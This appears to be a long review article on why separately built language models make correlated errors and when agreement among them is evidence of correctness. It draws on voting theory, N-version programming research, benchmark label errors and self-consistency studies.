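Correlations for individual pairs vary widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.161, which makes them worth 1.72 votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603, which makes them worth only 1.25 votes, although they also come from different companies.

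Correlations also vary between tasks. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from different families, so two models count as about 1.31 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which reduces two models to 1.13 votes. Some overlap in forecasting is unavoidable because all forecasters get surprising events wrong. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

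*Odds Law* (2026) explains that an effective number of votes describes how sharply a panel's vote share concentrates around its average, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. The formula gives about 3.2 effective votes for the huge panel in the earlier example with 1,200 questions, but that panel was right on only 83% of the questions, compared with 90% for three equally accurate independent voters.

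### Unanimous judges and contested answers

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and matched the human majority on 290 of those, or 90.9%. To estimate how independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated votes that kept each judge's pattern of errors at three levels of difficulty but removed any other correlation between them. In the simulation, unanimous verdicts were right 99.99% of the time. The real panel was unanimously wrong on 29 items, while the expected number from the simulation was less than one.

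However, an "error" here means only that a judge's answer differed from the most common human label. The dataset was built to study disagreement between people, and a third of Kohli's sample is made up of the items on which people disagreed most. That third contains 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, while the least contested third contains 5. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the answer that Kohli counted as the panel's mistake. For 22 of the 51 items, even the most common label had less than half of the human votes. If all nine judges agree with a large minority whose reading of the sentences is defensible, the measured correlation rises even though no judge got a fact wrong.

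Two of Kohli's checks suggest that contested labels aren't the main cause of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 effective votes. The low number of effective votes therefore seems fairly reliable, but the 9% error rate for unanimous verdicts is less certain and could be considerably lower on questions with a definite answer.

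### When every model fails

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted how often every model in a panel was wrong on the same problem, which can't be worked out from correlations between pairs. The panel had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

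All 67 models failed on 5.2% of these problems, so every pair in the study had a joint error rate of at least 5.2%. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

Chen also tried to predict the all-wrong rate from the overlap between pairs. The method assumes that each right or wrong result depends on a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and it sets the correlations between those scores to match the pairwise overlap. It predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems when it used one average correlation for all pairs, and on 2.3% when it used a separate correlation for each pair. The observed rate was more than twice as high. An earlier version of the analysis used the ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong scores instead and predicted only 0.16%, a 32-fold gap from the observed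 rate that Chen now attributes to using the wrong correlations.

Even perfectly accurate figures for every pair of models couldn't determine how often three or more models are all wrong on the same question. Chen's proof uses an example with four questions and three models.

| Question | Models that fail in the first case | Models that fail in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
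| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both cases, each model fails on two of the four questions and each pair fails together on exactly one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are the same. But in the first case the three models never all fail on the same question, while in the second they all fail on one of the four. Any prediction for a panel of three or more models therefore needs a further assumption about how failures cluster, such as Chen's bell curve. With two models, the error rates and correlation are enough to determine exactly how often both fail.

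The format of the questions also matters. For every multiple-choice question from GPQA Diamond, at least one of the 52 models compared chose the right answer. With four options and 52 models, at least one is likely to be right by luck. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). A smaller group of models is more likely to all be wrong together, which may explain part of the difference. Five AI judges marked the answers, and the 12.7% figure falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 24.1% if all five must approve.

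### Failing together without giving the same answer

Chen's all-wrong rate of 5.2% includes every question that all 67 models got wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. All 67 therefore gave the same wrong answer on at most 5.2% of questions, and possibly far fewer.

Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong in Kohli's results, the judges gave the same wrong label on 29 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. On yes/no questions, models that are all wrong must have given the same answer, because there is only one wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes/no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 (5.7%).

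When questions have more answer options, a large group of models rarely all give the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. All 37 missed 160 of the questions. On those 160, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%. All 37 gave the same wrong answer on only one question, and 36 shared a wrong answer on six more.

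In six of those seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous agreement against the key was therefore better evidence of a bad question than of a shared misconception. Bradley adds that such questions are rare and that the key is usually right. But they can make up a large part of the few cases in which nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer, so researchers need to inspect these cases before counting them as shared errors. Chen kept only programming problems whose reference solution passed the tests, and all 18 models still failed on 5 of the 63.

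### A majority vote on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. The models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, had no internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 87% figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, which is an average over pairs of models. A figure for a whole group of failing models depends on the size of the group. If, for example, the figure is the share of those models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. Manrique and colleagues give no chance baseline that would show how much of the 87% is surprising.

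The 15 models were right on about 75% of the questions on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, even if all the wrong answers to each question had matched. The most popular answer was right on only 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer was outvoted on about 14%.

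The vote lost to Gemini partly because of correlation and partly because the panel gave equal votes to much weaker models, two of which scored below 60%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and a user without an answer key wouldn't have known which model to trust instead. Kohli found a similar pattern with nine judges. On the main dataset, the panel scored 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%, but on two related datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

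Only five of the Colombian questions were missed by all 15 models, and most of those were unusual. On two, the correct choice was an option such as "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a more concrete option instead. A third asked about a resolution whose text the models had not received, a fourth was ambiguous, and a fifth depended on a disputed point of doctrine. Another question, which only one model got right, had an answer option that gave a penalty as "thirty percent (10%)".

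## Why do separately built systems fail on the same questions?

Software engineers ran into shared errors decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without conferring, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Some engineers also saw this as a cheap way to test software, in which testers would assume an output was correct if two versions produced it. Both uses depend on separate programmers rarely making the same mistake. Extra versions used to be expensive, but language models have made them cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

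### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for the same task, which was to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could use any textbook but could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

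The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those, although it failed on only 936 of the million inputs overall.

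Some of the students who wrote the programs made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so in the 1,255 cases where programs failed together, they didn't necessarily give the same wrong output. Comparing their outputs could have exposed some of these failures.

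Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In a study of six programs at his university, the developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults doesn't measure independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, using a method close to the critics' own, tested for independence and also rejected it.

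Voting still reduced failures. According to the reply, a single program failed on average on 700 of every million inputs, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

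### How uneven difficulty produces joint errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common beyond the task. They imagine a large population of programmers and write θ for the share whose programs would fail on a given input. If two programs come from this population at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². The rate of joint error is the average of θ² over all inputs:

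joint error = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the overlap expected from independent failures, and the second is the extra overlap from uneven difficulty.

Suppose two programs never fail on the easy half of a set of questions, and each has a 40% chance of failing on any question in the hard half, regardless of whether the other fails. Each program fails on 20% of questions overall, so if their failures were independent across the whole set, both would fail on 4% of questions. But both fail on 16% of the hard questions and none of the easy ones, which is 8% overall. When one program fails, the question must be a hard one, so the other's chance of failing is 40% rather than 20%.

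Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs fail independently overall only if a randomly chosen program is equally likely to fail on every input that can occur. The more reliable the programs are, the larger the factor by which their rate of joint failure can exceed what independence predicts. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program correctly handles the most common input, which makes up 99% of the total. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. Two random programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts, because all the failures fall on the remaining 1% of inputs.

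Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A or θ_B:

joint error = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A fails on 40% of the first half of the questions and none of the second, while method B does the reverse. The two never fail together, whereas independence predicts that both would fail on 4% of the questions. If B instead fails on 20% of the questions in each half, the joint error rate is 4%, as independence predicts.

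Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment probably wouldn't reduce correlated failures much. So whether two AI models come from different companies matters only if the companies' methods make different questions hard for each model.

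For language models, θ is the share of models that get a question wrong, whatever the reason. A question that most people find easy can have a high θ if many models have learned the same misconception.

### Overlapping training text

Overlap in training text is the most obvious possible cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists it, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons why forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini err in the same direction, but tests none of them. Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors if they have the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes. Such models may also have similar training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training text.

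*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) compared text classifiers trained on different collections of text. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but two trained on different collections made errors on different inputs more often than two trained on the same collection. This is direct evidence that shared training text makes errors overlap, although the models were tiny by current standards and sorted text into categories instead of answering questions.

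A second experiment concerns repeated misconceptions. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), assigned it 59%. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, the figure was about 49%, and no size of model favoured the correct solution.

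Random mistakes in the training text may therefore partly cancel out, while a mistake that follows a consistent rule can persist. But the three smaller models didn't favour the correct solution even when the errors were random. In another experiment, the models did favour the correct solution over a single false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation. Krestnikov also didn't compare the errors of two models trained on overlapping text. Commercial models may plausibly share errors because their training text contains the same misconceptions, but this remains a conjecture.

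### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models can also give similar answers when a question has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, sampled 50 responses per model to each request, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They scored how similar the responses were using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The maximum score was 1, and responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, including "with bold, eye-catching", to advertise a line of phone cases.

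These scores are less striking than they look, because responses with different ideas can also score high. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Half of those pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Responses in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

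These results show that different models can have the same default answer when the question leaves them free to choose. They don't measure error, because a river is a good metaphor for time. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest shared data pipelines or training on text that other models wrote. The second idea has some experimental support. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that such training can make models behave more alike, but can also teach a model concepts missing from its own data. Companies don't disclose enough about their training data to determine how much of the overlap between commercial models comes from this.

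### Does post-training make models alike?

Companies use similar methods for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and this could push their models towards the same answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared successive stages of post-training in four open models to find where convergence begins. Repeated responses from a single model were already very similar after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Later training on human preferences and checkable answers made them only slightly more similar.

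Fortier and colleagues then ran that first stage themselves on Llama-3.1 8B, which had so far been trained only to predict text. Their 950 general examples included no metaphors, so they added 30 to teach the format, none of them about the topics they would test. The model still came to favour particular comparisons for four of the five topics. Next, they added one example metaphor for each topic. When it used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the new responses. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the figure was only 1% to 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still most often compared time to a river. The model began using an implausible metaphor about time only when the examples included five to seven copies of it.

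In this experiment, post-training mostly brought out and strengthened preferences the model already had, which increased convergence within that model. It is still a conjecture that post-training also makes models from different companies share factual errors. In a preliminary analysis, how often a phrase appeared in the training text did not by itself predict which answers the models converged on.

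### Habits about answer options

On multiple-choice tests, a model's tendency to pick one letter can look like knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) asked 24 models each of 500 questions four times, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared once at every letter. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, chose A in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order, which made it look knowledgeable on the questions whose answer was A.

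Ali looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what the models' overall skill and the questions' difficulty would produce. The largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question, and it depended mainly on Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the right option in each of the four positions. Little of the pattern was left, and what remained came mostly from near-duplicate models such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Letter preference therefore does cause correlated results, but one weak model accounted for most of the effect in this study. The test could have missed patterns that involved only a few questions.

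Models can also choose an option because of its wording. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On one of those three, it kept choosing that answer even when Bradley showed it only the options. Bradley then gave those options to other models and took the results as a sign that models may favour the same wording, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only one question.

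### Faulty questions and hard questions

Some of the measured overlap in errors consists of correct answers that were marked wrong. This happens when the answer key is wrong and both models answer correctly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two other causes: a question may have several valid readings, or a grading program may accept "4" but reject "4.00".

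Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort the results of accurate models most. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 questions and two weak models answer all 20 correctly, so these are counted as matching mistakes. Both models are also wrong on 100 other questions and give the same wrong answer on 40 of them. Their measured matching rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. Two stronger models also answer the 20 correctly, but they are both wrong on only 10 other questions and match on 4. Their measured rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%, although the true rate is 40% for both pairs.

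Faulty questions matter most on benchmarks that models have nearly solved. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on four benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models. The true share could be higher still, because the search for faulty questions would miss any on which all the models agreed with the answer key.

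A faulty answer key can also hide shared errors, because if two models learned the same wrong label, the key would mark both as correct. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones. One leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because it had trained on them.

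None of these studies measures how much of the correlation between models comes from faulty answer keys, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of about 0.39 across the whole dataset. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were worth 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. Contested labels might therefore explain about a quarter of the correlation on that task, though the share could be somewhat higher or lower if the clearer items also differed in other ways. Faulty questions explain much more of the extreme cases, including six of the seven questions on which nearly all of Bradley's 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer.

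Models also fail on the same questions when an incorrect answer key is unlikely to be the cause. This happened on the forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, where real events determined the correct answers, and on the programming problems that Chen had screened for faulty solutions.

Accurate models also fail mostly on hard questions, so the Eckhardt and Lee model predicts that their few failures will overlap heavily. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors even after adjusting for developer, architecture and size, but that adjustment doesn't rule out difficulty as the reason. The other evidence on difficulty is mixed. In Ali's study, difficulty and overall skill almost reproduced the pattern of right and wrong answers once letter preference was accounted for. Goel and colleagues, who also considered which option the models chose, found them only slightly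 more similar on harder questions.

Both results could be true, because difficulty can explain why two models fail on the same question without explaining why they give the same wrong answer. If two models picked answers at random on questions that were too hard for them, their wrong answers would match only as often as chance predicts. On Helm they matched nearly twice as often, so something must make one wrong option more likely than the others for both models, whether that is a misconception in their training text or a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong.

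## When does agreement between models that have not conferred track the truth?

Separately built models share many errors, but their agreement can still be good evidence that an answer is right. Two studies from July 2026 seem to conflict. One found that agreement between different models indicates the correct answer more reliably than agreement among one model's repeated answers. The other found that when a leading model's repeated answers to hard science questions strongly agreed, they were still wrong almost half the time.

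### Four models that work alone

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and the baseline chose among them by self-consistency vote. For the jury method, the other three models each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. The method returned the candidate whose answer matched the most jurors and used Qwen's samples only to break ties. Both methods chose from the same 12 candidates, so the comparison measures only how well they choose.

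The jury scored higher than self-consistency on all seven benchmarks. Its largest gain was on AIME 2024, where it got 17 of the 30 problems right and self-consistency got 11, a difference of 20 percentage points. Qwen's candidates included a correct answer to only 17 problems, so no method of choosing among them could have done better. The gain on OlympiadBench, from 65.4% to 72.6%, is more reliable because that benchmark has 674 problems. On GPQA Diamond the gain was 2.6 points, which could be chance. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, self-consistency already scored above 95% and the jury added at most 1.4 points.

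Part of the gain could come from the other models being better than Qwen. Liu checked this by comparing panels of different models with panels of repeated samples from one model, averaged over all four models. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Of these three benchmarks, only AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems, showed a clear benefit from using different models rather than better ones.

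Agreement was also a sign of correctness for computer programs. Because the same program can be written in many ways, Liu counted programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of test inputs, about 25 per problem. On 147 of 164 problems, all four models' programs agreed, and 95.2% of those programs passed a separate set of tests. On the other 17 problems, the pass rate was 52.9%. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found a similar benefit when three models judged whether proofs were valid. In a check on 600 held-out cases, 86.1% of the proofs that all three accepted were valid, compared with 77.6% of those that a majority accepted. However, requiring all three to accept a proof also meant rejecting more valid proofs.

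### How likely is a unanimous mistake?

Liu also built a mathematical model of the panel from three measurements: the models' average accuracy *a*, their average error correlation ρ, and the probability *s* that a model that gets a problem wrong gives the one popular wrong answer. Any other wrong answer is assumed to be unique to the model that gave it. Each problem has its own probability *p* that a model will solve it. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with average *a* and a spread that produces the correlation ρ. The probability that all M models give the same wrong answer is then

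shared-error floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

The expectation E[(1 − p)^M] is the probability that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all give the popular wrong answer. Liu calls the result a floor because no method that uses only agreement can detect these errors. For two models, the expectation equals the earlier joint-error formula, and s² is how often their wrong answers match.

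The table applies this to models that are right 80% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.4.

| Chance that a wrong model gives the popular wrong answer | Two models share an error | Answers both agree on that are right | Four models share an error | Unanimous answers of four that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 96% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 8.4% | 89% | 3.3% | 95% |

Going from two models to four cuts shared errors by a factor of about eight if the models' wrong answers tend to differ, but only by a factor of about two and a half if nearly all of them are the same.

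To make predictions, Liu replaced *s* with the measured shares of up to six popular wrong answers. The predicted accuracy of the panel's most common answer was off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where the formula gave 53% and the panel scored 43%. Liu measured the inputs on the same questions as the outcomes, so the good fit shows that a few numbers can summarise a panel, but not that they can forecast its accuracy on new questions. In a stricter test, Liu took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks. The predictions were just as good, but accuracy and correlation still came from the benchmark under test. Using the formula on a new subject therefore requires a sample of questions with an answer key.

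### When all four models were wrong

Liu also had the four models answer directly and recorded when they all gave the same answer. The last column below, calculated from Liu's figures, is the odds that the panel's answer was right when the models were unanimous, divided by its odds across the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Panel's answers that were right | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right | Odds multiplied by |
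|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | about 10 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | no errors |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | no errors |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 5.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 2.8 |

Unanimity was evidence of correctness on every benchmark, but the risk that a unanimous answer was wrong varied a lot. On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on 26 of 198 questions, and 6 of those 26 answers (23%) were wrong.

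Liu reports no unanimous errors on 530 pooled mathematics problems, but the paper's own rates imply 2 unanimous errors on MATH-500 and 27 on OlympiadBench, so shared errors are not negligible in mathematics generally. All 16 unanimous answers on the two AIME sets were correct, but that result is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

Liu examined the six GPQA errors. Two were correct answers in the wrong format, such as "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". In a third, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation (the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms) as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram. These are the same quantity in different units, so the models shared a convention rather than an error in chemistry, and their answer is wrong only if the question required a value per gram.

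A physics question is a clearer example of a shared mistake. All four models calculated that a particle in an accelerator makes 2,500 revolutions, but the answer key gives 3,536, which is larger by a factor of √2. The identical answers suggest that the models shared an assumption about how to set up the problem, rather than making separate arithmetic errors.

The panel's scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are surprisingly low. In Ding's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 63% of 48 GPQA questions correctly, compared with 36.9% for Liu's whole panel. Liu used greedy decoding for the single answers, which always picks the most likely token, but the paper doesn't report a token limit or whether the models' reasoning modes were on. The published prompt contains only the problem, and the GPQA answers that Liu quotes are free text, so the models probably never saw the four options. This would make the questions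 harder and the grading less reliable.

These settings could bias the results in both directions. Strict grading would count some correct unanimous answers as shared errors, while settings that lowered Qwen's score would leave the jury more room to improve on it. When Liu replaced DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the panel's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70% to 90%. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often the strongest models are unanimously wrong.

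### One model's agreement with itself

Ding studied whether self-consistency can serve as a confidence score. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each gave a set of GPQA and AIME questions to two models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, or to one model with two kinds of prompt. They drew 50 samples per question, or 265,000 in total. Ding measured the rank correlation between a model's self-consistency on a question and whether its most common answer was right.

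The correlation between self-consistency and correctness was positive in all twelve sets of results, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The highest possible value is usually below 1 because an answer can only be right or wrong. If half the answers were right and no two questions had the same self-consistency, a perfect signal would have a correlation of about 0.87.

On GPQA, self-consistency was the weakest sign of a right answer for the largest model, gpt-4.1. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Across all cases, its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. High self-consistency thus multiplied the odds of a right answer by only about 1.2, compared with about 1.9 for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini when prompted to reason step by step.

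The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with known versions from April 2025, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples of each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, and gpt-4.1 was again more self-consistent. The difference between the models in how well self-consistency predicted correctness was too small to be conclusive.

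Some of this self-agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though both figures are highly uncertain. Its most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that 18% to 22% of the answers that language models gave in every order were wrong, so a user who trusted only those answers would still accept some errors.

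Ding's comparison with Anthropic's models is exploratory, with 10 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent of the three models tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate. Ding then compared each Claude model with gpt-4.1 on the 46 questions that were in both sets of tests.

| Compared with gpt-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Matching rate | Expected by chance |
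|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preferences among the options. The result for Opus could be due to chance, and a few of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key.

A rough estimate from Ding's figures suggests that agreement from gpt-4.1, the weaker model, added little or nothing to the evidence that Sonnet's answers were correct. The Claude models each agreed with gpt-4.1 on 48% to 63% of the 46 questions, or 22 to 29 questions. Sonnet and gpt-4.1 gave the same wrong answer on 10, so between 34% and 45% of their agreed answers were wrong, while Sonnet alone was wrong on 37% of its 48 questions. Sonnet's self-consistency was a better guide, since only 20% of the answers it gave in at least 80% of its samples were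 wrong.

### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

Voting over a model's samples can consistently pick a wrong answer even though each sample is a separate random draw. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer becomes almost certain to win as more samples are drawn. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines the vote margin as the probability of the right answer minus that of the likeliest wrong answer. Extra samples help when the margin is positive and do harm when it is negative. In a test on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in at least one of a model's samples but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems.

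Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much wrong agreement such fixed preferences can explain. They used Ding's data, in which several participants had often run the same question. For each run with a wrong majority, they used the other runs of that question to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer. They then simulated runs of 50 independent votes with those probabilities, kept the ones in which a wrong answer won, and compared the winner's vote share in these simulations with that in the real runs.

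When gpt-4.1's majority answer on GPQA was wrong, it received about 87% of the votes on average. The average for all majority answers was 89%, so right and wrong majorities must have had similar vote shares. In the simulations, winning wrong answers received about 79% of the votes, so the model's preferences accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the observed share. Across the GPT-4.1 family, preferences accounted for 81% to 93% of the wrong agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

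The remaining agreement means that samples within a run resembled each other more than fixed preferences predict. The participants used different prompts, which may have changed the model's preferences between runs. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary this way in simulations, they got more than enough agreement to account for the remainder on AIME. They also tested five open-weight models with the same procedure throughout, and fixed preferences explained essentially all of the wrong agreement on both benchmarks. Because both the models and the procedure differed, this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is unusual.

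Once a user has enough samples to know which answer a model prefers, more samples from that model add almost no evidence about whether the answer is right. A different model can add some if its preferences differ. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this with five small models from different developers in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. In the 5% of cases where a model's repeated responses were most alike, other models' responses differed more from the model's wrong answers than from its right ones.

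### Why the two studies reach different results

Liu's main results concern agreement between models, while most of Ding's concern one model's agreement with itself. In Liu's data, the average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers. This favours asking a second model over sampling the same one again, but the correlation was only slightly lower between developers than between Qwen sizes. On AIME 2024, the vote share within one model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the vote share across models did, although the mixed panel gave more right answers overall.

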